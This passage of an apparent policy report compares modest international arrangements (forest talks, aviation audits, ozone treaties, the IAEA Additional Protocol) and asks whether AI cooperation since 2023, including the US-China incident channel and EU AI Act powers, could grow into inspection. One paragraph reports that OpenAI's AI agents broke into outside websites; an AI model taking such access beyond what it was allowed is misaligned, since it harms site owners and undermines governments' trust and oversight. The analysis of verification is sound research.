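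The Forum was therefore probably designed as a decoy, but it is much less certain that it replaced a treaty governments would otherwise have signed. An AI body would be similar if governments created it during a public campaign for inspections, gave it no power to inspect, and promised to reconsider after several years.

### Aviation safety audits

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency founded in 1944, sets safety standards for air travel. Each country is responsible for making its own airlines follow them. In 1995 some governments complained that ICAO had no way to find out whether countries were doing so, and ICAO set up a voluntary assessment programme. Its teams visited only countries that agreed, and examined personnel licensing, aircraft operation and airworthiness.

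The teams completed 67 assessments in two years and confirmed a worldwide problem with safety oversight, according to ICAO's *Evolution from voluntary assessment to mandatory audits*. A 1997 conference of national aviation chiefs considered the results and made 38 recommendations, including a mandatory programme. The stated reason for making it mandatory was fairness, since compulsory audits paid for from ICAO's regular budget would apply the same criteria to every country.

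ICAO's members approved the change to mandatory audits in October 1998, and the audits began on 1 January 1999. Every member had to sign the same agreement with ICAO, without changes, and receive auditors within three years. Warwick, reporting from the meeting in Montreal, wrote that the programme covered all 185 members and gave ICAO its first "enforcement" powers. But ICAO could not fine anybody and relied largely on telling other countries what its auditors had found.

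No strong group opposed the audits. Some governments worried that competitors would exploit the findings, and the members agreed that nobody should use the audits for purposes other than safety, as FlightGlobal reported. ICAO at first showed the results only to the assessed country. From 1999 it gave the other members a summary, and later the full report. In 2005 the audits expanded from the original three subjects to all of ICAO's safety standards.

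The ICAO case is the clearest of the four cases in which a modest arrangement increased the demand for a stronger one. Its voluntary assessments produced the evidence that governments used to justify compulsory audits. ICAO credits the "initial success" of the voluntary programme for its members' decision, although it has an obvious interest in telling its history this way.

Pressure from the United States also helped bring about compulsory audits. Since 1992 it had been assessing foreign aviation authorities on its own and restricting flights by airlines from countries that failed. Many governments would have preferred an international auditor to an American one, so ICAO might have introduced compulsory audits even without the voluntary programme, though it would have had less evidence of how widespread the problem was.

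The first step was also more intrusive than an exchange of reports. From the start, ICAO's teams visited the countries they assessed, and governments later lost the right to refuse them. The auditors mainly examined whether a country's regulator could supervise its airlines, which threatened few military or commercial secrets. The nearest equivalent for AI would be auditors who visit a national AI regulator and check whether it has the staff and legal powers to supervise the country's AI laboratories. Such audits could expand as ICAO's did without bringing foreign inspectors much closer to a laboratory's code.

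### The ozone treaties

Scientists warned in the 1970s that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. In negotiations on a treaty, the United States, Canada and the Nordic countries wanted to restrict the use of CFCs. The European Community, whose companies were large producers, preferred a limit on production capacity, which those companies could have met for some time without cutting output.

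The two sides could not agree, so the Vienna Convention of March 1985 contained no limits on CFCs. It committed governments to research, monitoring and information sharing. A separate resolution called for further talks, with the aim of adopting a protocol on CFCs in 1987.

The governments met that target with the Montreal Protocol of September 1987, which required industrialised countries to halve their consumption of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. Members also agreed to ban imports of CFCs from countries that did not join.

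Two changes between 1985 and 1987 made agreement easier. In May 1985, British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Nobody had yet proved that CFCs were the cause, but the news increased public concern. In 1986 the main American producers said they could accept international limits. They expected to develop substitutes, and they did not want American law to restrict them while foreign competitors remained unrestricted. Downs and his co-authors' doubts about the protocol's depth are relevant here because companies that can profit from substitutes give up less by accepting cuts.

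The modest convention did not remove the demand for limits. The governments that had wanted them in 1985 kept asking for them, and the resolution gave those governments a forum and a date. The convention's contribution is harder to judge, because the same governments might have returned after the Antarctic discovery and negotiated limits in a single treaty even if the Vienna conference had failed completely.

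The ozone talks and the Forum on Forests both had a deadline for considering stronger rules, so a planned next step does not by itself explain why their results differed. Important opponents found new reasons to agree before the deadline in the ozone talks but not in the forest talks.

The ozone treaties are also a limited guide to inspection. They moved from voluntary information sharing to binding limits and compulsory reporting of how much of each controlled chemical governments produce, import and export, but the protocol does not provide for factory inspections.

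### Conditions that differed between the cases

The conditions facing governments when they considered the stronger agreement were quite different in the four cases.

| | Biological weapons | Forests | Aviation | Ozone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of complying | High, because inspectors might see biodefence work and business secrets | High for countries that depend on logging or clearing land | Moderate, mainly the cost of a competent regulator | Falling, as companies expected to sell substitutes |
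| Holdouts | The United States, and others with conflicting demands | Several large forest countries, and the United States | None strong enough to stop the change | The European Community and others, until 1987 |
| Workable check | Disputed, because so many sites could do weapons work | Satellites could detect clearing, but there was no agreed limit to check | Visits to one national authority per country | Production and trade figures from a small number of producers |
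| Penalty for staying out | None specific to the protocol | None | Bad publicity and possible American restrictions on flights | A ban on trade in CFCs with members |

The arrangements that grew stronger were less burdensome, had fewer determined opponents and carried some penalty for staying out. The two that stayed weak were very burdensome and had no comparable penalty. Because these conditions mostly occurred together, it is unclear from these cases which of them mattered most. Governments could monitor forests from space but had no agreed limit to enforce, which suggests that a workable way to check compliance is not enough to strengthen an arrangement. The Biological Weapons Convention shows that broad support is not enough either if a country too important to leave out refuses.

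Inspecting AI laboratories, like the stronger agreements in the two weak cases, would have a high cost and could fail if either the United States or China refused. The prospects for a workable check are more encouraging. Large data centres are expensive and few, so in this respect they resemble Mahley's chemical plants more than his biological laboratories. A finished model is harder to track because people can copy it and run it on less conspicuous machines.

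Governments could penalize non-members by restricting sales of advanced chips to them, much as the ozone treaty restricted trade in CFCs. This would put little pressure on the United States, whose companies design most of those chips, and the pressure on China would weaken as its own chips improved. A penalty that affected mainly smaller countries would not bring in the two most important holdouts.

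### Why four chosen cases cannot give a rate

The four arrangements were deliberately chosen to include two that grew stronger and two that did not, so they cannot be used to estimate how often modest arrangements grow stronger. Even if only 10 of every 100 did, picking two of those 10 and two of the other 90 would still give a rate of 50 percent.

A random sample of four arrangements would not help much. If two of the four grew stronger, the usual 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 7 to 93 percent. Because of confounding, even an exact rate would not show whether the modest step had made a difference.

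The classification also depends on when it is made, because an arrangement that looks permanent after ten years may change after twenty, and promising negotiations can collapse in a day. ICAO's assessments were still voluntary in 1996, and the Vienna Convention had no limits on CFCs in 1986. The Biological Weapons Convention, by contrast, appeared to be moving towards inspection for most of the 1990s.

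The cases still rule out the most sweeping claims. Aviation and ozone show that modest arrangements do not always become permanent substitutes for stronger ones, and forests and biological weapons show that they do not always grow, even over several decades.

To estimate a rate, researchers would have to list every modest international arrangement founded in a given period, without knowing how each one turned out. They would then record whether anybody sought stronger powers, who refused, and whether the refusal relied on the existing arrangement. They would also need to compare these cases with similar problems for which governments had set up no modest body. Such problems are easy to overlook because they leave no secretariat, archive or official history.

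## What the Additional Protocol shows about gradual growth

The Additional Protocol supplements a state's safeguards agreement with the IAEA, giving inspectors more information and access to more places. Earlier inspections relied on the comprehensive safeguards agreement, a model from the early 1970s under which a state without nuclear weapons places all its nuclear material under safeguards. In practice, inspectors mostly checked what a state had declared. The IAEA's governing board approved the protocol's model text in 1997, after the discovery of Iraq's hidden weapons programme had exposed the limits of this approach. Each state decides for itself whether to adopt the protocol, so there are nearly two hundred separate decisions to examine.

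### How many states have joined

The table shows how many protocols entered into force each year, based on the dates in the IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols*, which runs to the end of 2024.

| Period | New protocols in each year | Total at the end of the period |
|---|---|---|
| 1997–2000 | 1, 4, 3, 3 | 11 |
| 2001–2005 | 5, 3, 9, 23, 8 | 59 |
| 2006–2010 | 8, 11, 5, 8, 11 | 102 |
| 2011–2015 | 10, 5, 3, 2, 3 | 125 |
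| 2016–2020 | 2, 4, 2, 2, 1 | 136 |
| 2021–2024 | 2, 2, 2, 1 | 143 |

The totals for 2000 and 2005 are probably several states too low. For the thirteen countries that have joined the European Union since 2004, the list gives only the date they joined the EU's joint protocol, and some already had protocols of their own. The jump in 2004 came largely from fourteen EU members bringing the protocol into force on the same day.

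Adoption of the Additional Protocol slowed from about nine states a year between 2001 and 2010 to fewer than two a year between 2021 and 2024. Many states took a long time to bring it into force after signing. The United States signed in 1998 and brought its protocol into force in 2009, and Timor-Leste took almost fifteen years.

On 30 June 2025, 144 states had a protocol in force, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). Of these, 138 also had comprehensive agreements. The other six were India and the five nuclear-weapon states that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises. Guinea and Somalia followed in 2026, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), bringing the total to at least 146.

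### The states that have not joined

In mid-2025, 47 states had a safeguards agreement but no Additional Protocol in force. Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Saudi Arabia, Syria and Venezuela were not on the IAEA's list, which means its board had not approved a protocol text for them. Algeria, Belarus, Iran, Malaysia and Tunisia had signed a protocol but not brought it into force.

Brazil has long argued that states without nuclear weapons should not take on more duties while the nuclear powers keep their arsenals. Egypt objects that Israel remains outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Brazil and Argentina have also inspected each other's nuclear plants through a joint agency since the early 1990s. In 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their nuclear exports, agreed that for sales of enrichment technology they would, for the time being, accept a regional system of this kind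 in place of the protocol. The joint agency fairly clearly reduced the pressure on the two countries to accept the stronger protocol, although its own inspections were already intrusive.

### What the protocol lets the IAEA conclude

For a state with only a comprehensive safeguards agreement, the IAEA usually concludes that declared nuclear material remained in peaceful use. If the state also has an Additional Protocol, inspectors can look more thoroughly for undeclared material and activities. Once the IAEA has completed its evaluation and found no sign of either, it draws the "broader conclusion" that all the state's nuclear material remained in peaceful activities.

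For 2024, the IAEA drew the broader conclusion for 75 of the 137 states that had both agreements. According to the European Union, the number was again 75 for 2025, and the IAEA was still evaluating another 63 states. A protocol gives inspectors access as soon as it enters into force, but the broader conclusion can take much longer. Morocco's protocol entered into force in 2011, and Morocco first received the broader conclusion for 2024.

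The IAEA reconsiders the conclusion every year. Ukraine did not receive it for 2025, because conditions outside its control prevented inspectors from verifying some of the material it had declared.

### How Iran's inspections shrank

Iran signed an Additional Protocol in December 2003, after its secret enrichment work was exposed, but never ratified it. It applied the terms provisionally until February 2006, and again from January 2016 under a nuclear deal with six world powers. It stopped on 23 February 2021, after the United States had left the deal. Since then, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), inspectors have been unable to make any of the extra visits the protocol allows. They also lost access to the workshops where Iran makes centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium.

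Inspections under Iran's older comprehensive agreement continued for four more years. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran had failed to comply with that agreement. Israel attacked Iran the next day, the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June, and the IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety. In July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. The two sides agreed on a new arrangement in Cairo in September, but Iran ended it on 20 November, the day the board passed another resolution. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026.

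In June 2026 the head of the IAEA said a US-Iran deal gave inspectors access, but Iran's deputy foreign minister said there were no plans to admit them (Reuters, *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says*, 2026). In September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council. By 19 November inspectors had still not entered the bombed sites (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). In the previous quarter they had inspected only the undamaged Bushehr power plant.

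Iran blames the attacks. In a February 2026 letter quoted by the IAEA, it called normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable" under such conditions. Iran's envoy said in November that holding Iran responsible reversed cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) from Press TV, an Iranian state outlet. The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026) reports that Iran's nuclear chief said on 29 November that the IAEA could not demand inspections of sites under threat while refusing to condemn the strikes.

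Iran ended the newer, wider form of access first, and the older form lasted more than four years longer. That was valuable because inspectors could still verify Iran's enriched uranium. Just before the attacks, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched up to 60 percent, close to weapons grade, and inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms of it. The IAEA can no longer say where the material is.

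In its report of 13 November, the agency encouraged "technical and gradual measures" that would allow inspectors to return, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. The agency hoped these measures would also build confidence for a wider agreement. But Iran already has a legal duty to admit inspectors under its comprehensive agreement, so the measures would only restore access that it once gave.

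### Whether the older system made the reform possible

Supporters of gradual growth can argue that the IAEA's staff, laboratories, legal texts and habits made the protocol possible. The protocol adds to an existing safeguards agreement and has no use without one, which supports their argument. Some of the authority to look for hidden material also predated the protocol. The IAEA's members noted in a resolution that comprehensive agreements should let the agency verify the "correctness and completeness" of a declaration. Inspectors could therefore start looking beyond declared material without waiting for a new treaty.

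The older rules still shape daily work. Under the comprehensive agreement, inspectors concentrate on the stages of production closest to weapons material. According to its 2025 report, the IAEA applies this rule by estimating how long a state would need to follow each possible route to a bomb. It sorts the routes into those taking up to two years, two to five years, or longer, and checks the short ones most closely. Experts from thirteen countries and the European Commission helped develop the method. A new organisation would have had to find such experts and agree on such rules from scratch.

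The pattern among individual states gives much less support to gradual growth. Timor-Leste brought its comprehensive agreement and its protocol into force together in 2024, and Guinea and Somalia also brought both into force in 2026. These states did not need years of basic inspection before accepting wider inspection, and some states with decades of basic inspection still refuse the protocol. Experience seems to have helped the IAEA learn how to inspect more widely, but there is little sign that it made member states willing to accept wider inspection.

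How much the older system contributed depends on what governments would have built after Iraq if the IAEA had not existed. Two other bodies provide some evidence. In April 1991 the Security Council created a new commission to find Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its long-range missiles, and its inspectors were at work within months, though Iraq had just lost a war and had little choice. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which entered into force in 1997, set up its own inspectorate without first running a milder one. Governments can evidently create an intrusive inspectorate without a modest predecessor, although without the IAEA they might have taken longer to create one for nuclear material, or done it less well.

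### Whether Iraq caused the reform

A rival explanation is that the shock of discovering Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme caused the reform, and that routine inspections had hidden the need for it. The timing fits this explanation, because the rules on access hardly changed from the early 1970s to 1990, then changed substantially within seven years of the discovery.

During the 1980s, inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared sites and found no diversion of material, while Iraq worked on enrichment in places they did not see, including other buildings at a research centre they inspected. Their reassuring findings concealed this gap because they had checked only whether declared material was being diverted.

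The claim that this reassurance delayed reform depends on whether governments would have found the programme sooner without it. American and other intelligence agencies were watching Iraq independently and still missed much of what it was doing, so the IAEA's reports seem unlikely to have been the main reason the programme stayed hidden.

The discovery in Iraq also explains the model text better than it explains which states adopted it. Only eight protocols were in force at the end of 1999, and the busiest year was 2004, thirteen years after the discovery. Some states had more immediate reasons to sign. Libya, for example, admitted to a secret weapons programme in December 2003 and signed a protocol the following March.

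The shock and the existing system may both have been necessary. If so, it makes no sense to ask which deserves more credit. A table makes the problem easier to see.

| | No discovery like Iraq's | A discovery like Iraq's |
|---|---|---|
| With an existing nuclear inspectorate | 1970s and 1980s: access rules hardly change | 1991–1997: governments agree on wider access |
| Without one | Not observed | Not observed |

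Comparing the two observed periods suggests that the shock made a large difference when an inspectorate already existed. Judging the inspectorate's own contribution would require comparing the top row with the bottom row, which is empty.

### Whether the old agreement lets states avoid the new one

A supporter of the substitution view would say that the comprehensive agreement gave false assurance for about two decades and still lets states decline the protocol. The second claim has better evidence. For 2024, the IAEA certified that declared material had remained in peaceful use in 31 states with no protocol. Those states can cite this result as proof of good behaviour, although it doesn't show whether they have undeclared material.

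Weak terms can last a long time. In 1974 the IAEA introduced a standard small quantities protocol, which suspends most inspection for states with little or no nuclear material. Its board decided in 2005 that the original text was a weakness and approved a stricter one. Twenty years later, 13 states still had the original text, which does not require them to send an initial report on their nuclear material. By then 86 states had the stricter version, so the old terms were mainly an exception. The IAEA has also made the old terms less attractive by refusing to draw any conclusion about states that keep them.

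Although the comprehensive agreement was already in place, 138 states accepted the protocol as well. The European Union still calls on the remaining states to join the protocol and treats the two agreements together as the current standard.

The substitution view depends on what the 47 states without a protocol would do if the weaker option did not exist. If 30 of them would accept the protocol and 17 would reject inspection altogether, then offering the comprehensive agreement on its own would lose the IAEA wider access in 30 countries and gain it basic access in 17. If only 5 would accept the protocol and 42 would reject inspection, the weaker option would be well worth having. The status list cannot reveal these numbers, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty called for the comprehensive agreement long before the protocol existed.

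### Inspectors came first

The main limit of this case is that the IAEA already had inspectors, as its founding statute provided. The protocol is therefore evidence that inspection can widen, but not evidence that a scientific report or a hotline can turn into inspection. On the scale of seven AI functions, the IAEA was at on-site inspection both before and after the reform. The case supports Baker's advice to begin with a limited form of inspection.

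Voluntary reporting at the IAEA developed alongside compulsory duties rather than before them. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) explains that states can volunteer trade data and other details beyond what their agreements require, or send updates monthly instead of yearly. Inspectors find these reports useful partly because they can compare them with their own observations.

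### What carries over to AI

Krawec looked for AI counterparts to 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states, both for developing models and for the computing power behind them. She takes no position on whether there should be an "IAEA for AI". Three examples show how much the prospects for finding a counterpart differ.

- A public database of news, research papers, company announcements and chip shipments has high feasibility. Independent researchers could build it without anybody's consent.
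- Voluntary reports by developers, covering incidents, outside audits and the results of tests, have medium feasibility. Companies already publish some of this, and the threat of legislation might persuade them to publish more.
- Full lists of the hardware in each data centre have low feasibility, because somebody would need the power to demand them.

These ratings are one researcher's judgement, but they closely match the division between low-intrusion and intrusive functions. The first two tools would not create the power that the third requires, but they would make that power more useful if it ever existed, because the IAEA gets much of its confidence from comparing public information, states' declarations and its own measurements.

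Iran's case shows that public information can do little alone. In February 2026 the IAEA saw from commercial satellite images that vehicles were regularly visiting the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored enriched uranium. It asked for access, and Iran did not agree. An AI database might similarly reveal a new data centre without showing what anyone was training there.

Even full inspection can't settle what governments should do about the facts it establishes. Miles Brundage wrote *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”* while Iran was being bombed. He points out that the IAEA had access and credibility, and that hardly anyone doubted its main findings about Iran, yet war came anyway. He still supports the idea of a similar body for AI, and thinks computing supply chains are easier to monitor than nuclear ones because only one company makes the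 most advanced chipmaking machines.

Brundage also described a "last mile" problem. Inspectors could measure Iran's enrichment much more easily than they could tell whether its leaders had decided to build a bomb. For AI, he thought it might be quite feasible to track the ten largest data centres but much harder to track the top thousand, or to notice that a company had switched off an important safety feature. A modest body that grew into an inspectorate could therefore track the largest data centres and still miss an important change, such as a disabled safety feature.

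The IAEA's experience may also be a poor guide to who the inspectors would be. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, an analysis by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari published by Uppsala University in June 2026, covers 99 ways of checking compliance in 33 arms control treaties signed between 1959 and 2015. In treaties between two states, the parties inspected each other 95 percent of the time and used inspectors from an international organisation 4.9 percent of the time. Treaties with more members used inspectors from an international organisation 47.4 percent of the time. Such organisations also relied eight to nine times as often on remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals.

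Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a new AI organisation that would continuously monitor electricity use, chip exports and cloud computing, and send inspectors when something looked wrong. Unusual computing activity would trigger some inspections automatically, because states have been reluctant to accuse a country with a powerful protector. The proposal assumes that governments have already signed a treaty, so it doesn't address how to get them to agree.

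Staffing could be a serious obstacle to gradual growth. Nuclear and chemical inspectors earn roughly $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The IAEA could draw on experienced staff when governments wanted wider inspections, but an AI reporting office might lose its best people to AI companies long before it was asked to inspect them.

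If the United States and China made a bilateral agreement, they would probably follow the two-party pattern and send their own inspectors. The United States and the Soviet Union did this under their 1987 missile treaty, without an international agency's staff. Thirty Americans lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years, and Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. The people who write a UN report on AI or answer a multinational hotline would have no obvious part in such inspections. Their experience would be more useful for a treaty with many members, where a shared inspectorate is much more common.

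## How international AI arrangements have developed since 2023

Since 2023, governments have set up several international AI arrangements that are milder than inspection: a series of summits, a scientific report, a network of testing institutes, a UN panel with its own policy dialogue, and an American-Chinese incident channel. No treaty provides for inspectors at foreign AI laboratories. The existing arrangements are all young, but they offer the only direct evidence of whether modest cooperation on AI gains access or authority over time.

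### Summits, reports and testing institutes

The summits began at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, joined the European Union in signing a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. In Seoul the following May, sixteen companies promised to publish plans for handling severe risks. The next two summits, in Paris in 2025 and New Delhi in 2026, focused more on economic benefits. The United States and Britain declined to sign the Paris declaration, without penalty. None of the summit texts includes a way to check whether a government or company has kept its promises.

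The International AI Safety Report also began at the Bletchley summit. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, leads the experts who write it. They published an interim version in May 2024 and full reports in January 2025 and February 2026. They rely mainly on published research and have never had the power to make a company give them information.

The network of national AI institutes went further. Britain and the United States announced their institutes around the time of the Bletchley summit, and about a year later the two had moved from sharing methods to jointly testing models that companies had not yet released. Joint testing is the fourth of the seven functions. This is the best example so far of modest AI cooperation growing, although companies could still refuse the tests.

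The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members were nine countries and the European Union, but not China. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and its work now centres on the science of testing. The British institute had already replaced "safety" with "security" in its name, and the American one had dropped "safety" altogether. The new aims may help the network survive changes of government, since few politicians object to better measurement, but they also make it a less obvious place to propose inspections.

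The UN General Assembly created its scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025. The panel has forty members and covers only non-military uses of AI. The United States, home to most of the leading laboratories, voted against appointing the panel's members. The Dialogue, which first met in Geneva in July 2026, lets governments discuss the panel's findings but cannot make binding rules.

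Since 2023, international cooperation on AI has spread to new forums and new members, but none of the forums has gained the right to demand information from a company. This pattern resembles Schmitter's spill-around.

### The American-Chinese talks

The newest arrangement includes the United States and China, the two countries that matter most for frontier AI. They met officially in Geneva in May 2024 but held no second round under President Biden. Talks resumed in New York in September 2026, alongside trade negotiations led by Vice-Premier He Lifeng for China and by Treasury Secretary Bessent and the US trade representative, according to Caixin's *中美经贸磋商在纽约举行 并就人工智能问题举行对话* (2026). Later that month, Trump and Xi agreed in Washington to set up an AI dialogue and the incident channel.

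The announcement committed the two governments to very little. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), from China's state news agency, said the dialogue was for exchanging views on risks and benefits. The White House did not say when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it or what each side would share, as the Greek outlet InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) noted. The governments did not fully agree on a name for the technology either. Trump calls it "super intelligence", while Beijing said it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, but kept using "artificial intelligence".

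OpenAI had already acknowledged that its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks online by themselves, had broken into outside websites. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche asks how Washington or Beijing would convince the other that a similar break-in was not a deliberate attack. One reason for having a hotline is that either government could use it to explain such an incident, though the other would still have to decide whether to believe the explanation.

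Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this understanding. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has publicly explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor compliance.

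In 2024 Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House put this in writing. The 2026 understanding extends the idea to other military decisions, but the only description of it is Bessent's spoken account. This makes the commitment less precise than the 2024 one, and a government accused of breaking it could easily dispute what the two leaders had agreed.

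China's account of the Shenzhen meeting also promised more cooperation on AI, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

The officials' dialogue was separate from the leaders' meeting. The two governments had confirmed it for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report from 聯合新聞網. Public reporting does not establish whether it took place or what it produced. The known results from November, the military understanding and the general promise of cooperation, both came from the leaders' meeting.

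Officials were preparing the dialogue within the two countries' trade consultations, according to the Taiwanese report. Sheehan, MacCarthy and Schonander recommended nearly the opposite, urging governments to keep AI safety separate from disputes over chips. On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and two Chinese ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The leaders still met three days later, so the AI talks survived at least one quarrel over chips, perhaps because both leaders also wanted to protect their trade truce. But the link to trade could also end the talks if the truce fails.

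### Proposals for the next step

Some people involved want the channel to become more demanding. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by 玉渊谭天, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, cites a person involved in the Chinese negotiations who said there had been too little time in September for specific issues. The commentary proposes that the two countries first agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control, then settle which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what should happen if one side fails to report.

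The last item would add fixed deadlines and consequences for failing to report, so the channel would begin to resemble compulsory disclosure. The commentary does not explain who would discover that a report was missing, and the consequences would rarely apply without an independent source of information.

Gilad Abiri, writing in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), thinks the US and China should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Bessent has also suggested a wider agenda, which could include responses to uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Both suggestions would make the talks more practical, but neither involves foreign inspectors.

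Trump's position is unclear. He has declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, as VOA reported. On 20 November he said the United States and China could work together on safeguards, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). A reporting agreement between the two governments might be consistent with both statements, but a UN inspectorate clearly would not be. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP before the summit that an arms control treaty for AI was very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

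### Data that governments do not have

Lee and Hedlin describe a more immediate obstacle in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, an October 2026 article for the opinion service Project Syndicate. A government cannot pass on an incident report it never received, and companies in the United States and China do not currently provide the information an AI safety channel would need.

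No American federal law or regulation specifically requires AI companies to tell the government about safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. Some states have passed reporting laws, but two federal bills, the AI Incident Reporting Act and the FRONTIER Act, have stalled in Congress. In September, six technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House that commits them to finding and fixing safety problems, but it does not require them to notify a regulator and sets no reporting deadlines. A new federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force, is working on reporting arrangements, but it is not a regulator, so another body would have to make its recommendations binding.

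The American government also has limited means of checking what companies do tell it. Its main testing centre has a budget of $15 million a year, compared with almost $90 million for the British institute. American developers released 59 notable models in 2025 and British developers released one, so the American centre has about $250,000 for each notable American model. The comparison with Britain is rough because the British institute tests American models too.

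China has almost the opposite problem. Its government has broad authority over technology companies, and its internet regulator already requires safety tests and protection against loss of control. But several ministries and agencies share the work, and some lack technical staff. Many of the best-qualified people work at private research institutes that cannot demand access to a company's most advanced models or internal records. The government could easily order companies to report incidents, but officials might not recognise an incomplete report.

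Openly published models weaken incident reporting further in both countries. Once a company releases a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), anyone can run a copy, and the company sees much less of how the model is used. A duty to report incidents then covers only those the company hears about. Lee and Hedlin point to a scheme by the Chinese developer Z.ai and the safety organisation Concordia AI as a possible template. It sorts models into those safe to publish in full, those that need a staged or restricted release, and those whose release must wait for a review.

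The obstacle is an early test of the gradual-growth view. If functional spillover occurred, officials trying to run the channel would find it useless without compulsory reporting at home and would press for a law. Lee and Hedlin recommend such domestic reforms, including binding tests for frontier models and auditors whom the companies do not choose or pay. If Congress passed a reporting law and its sponsors argued that the channel depended on it, a modest international arrangement would have helped create a compulsory national power, though one that fell far short of admitting foreigners. If the bills remain stalled, the channel could carry diplomatic messages for years with very little in them that governments did not already know from the news.

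### The European Commission's power over models

One public body outside the national governments, the European Commission (the EU's executive), has gained intrusive powers over frontier AI. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The table compares this arrangement with the others.

| Arrangement | What it could require at its start | What it can require in December 2026 |
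|---|---|---|
| AI summits (November 2023) | Nothing | Nothing |
| International AI Safety Report (November 2023) | Nothing | Nothing |
| Network of national institutes (November 2024) | Nothing | Nothing; companies admit testers by agreement |
| UN panel and Global Dialogue (August 2025) | Nothing | Nothing |
| US-China dialogue and channel (September 2026) | Nothing in the published terms | Nothing in the published terms |
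| European Commission, under the AI Act (August 2024) | Nothing yet from developers of general-purpose models | Documents, access to a model for evaluation, and changes to it or its withdrawal from the EU market |

Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a model when a company's documents do not settle whether the company complies, or when it is investigating serious risks across the EU. It can demand access through the model's programming interface or by other technical means, including access to source code. A company that refuses can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's evaluators examine the model itself and have no general right under these rules to enter a data centre. The Act also exempts AI systems used exclusively for military purposes, so it does not cover the hardest part of the problem between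 Washington and Beijing.

These powers came mainly from ordinary EU lawmaking. The Commission's first proposal, in April 2021, had no specific rules for general-purpose models. EU governments added some in late 2022, and the European Parliament voted for stricter ones in June 2023, after ChatGPT became popular. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy argued for codes of conduct instead of binding duties on developers of such models. Negotiators chose binding duties the next month and applied the heaviest only to the most capable models.

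The voluntary code of practice for these models appeared in July 2025, after the Act, and gives companies a convenient way to show compliance. Meta refused to sign the code but remains bound by the law. The binding law came first and the voluntary code explained how to follow it, which is the reverse of the order that gradual growth predicts. The 2019 ethics guidelines that Pasqua traced influenced other parts of the Act, but they gave nobody access to a model.

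The EU AI Act contains one mechanism that the other arrangements could borrow. A panel of independent scientists can send the European Commission a formal alert about a model, and the Commission can respond with an evaluation. Scientific assessment can therefore lead directly to compulsory access, because legislators gave the Commission that power and linked it to the panel's alerts. The UN panel can publish the same warning, but no international body has a power that the warning could trigger.

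### Six years in nuclear and AI terms

The speed of gradual growth matters as well as its direction. The IAEA's model protocol came about six years after the 1991 discoveries in Iraq. The basic methods of making weapons material changed little in that time, so the new inspection rules still suited the technology well enough.

AI changes much faster. A common way of measuring this is the task horizon, the length of task that a model can complete half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. METR, an American organisation that tests AI systems, estimated in 2025 that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. More recent estimates are closer to four months. The number of doublings during a negotiation is

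length of the negotiation ÷ doubling time

Six years is 72 months, which gives 18 doublings at four months each and about ten at seven.

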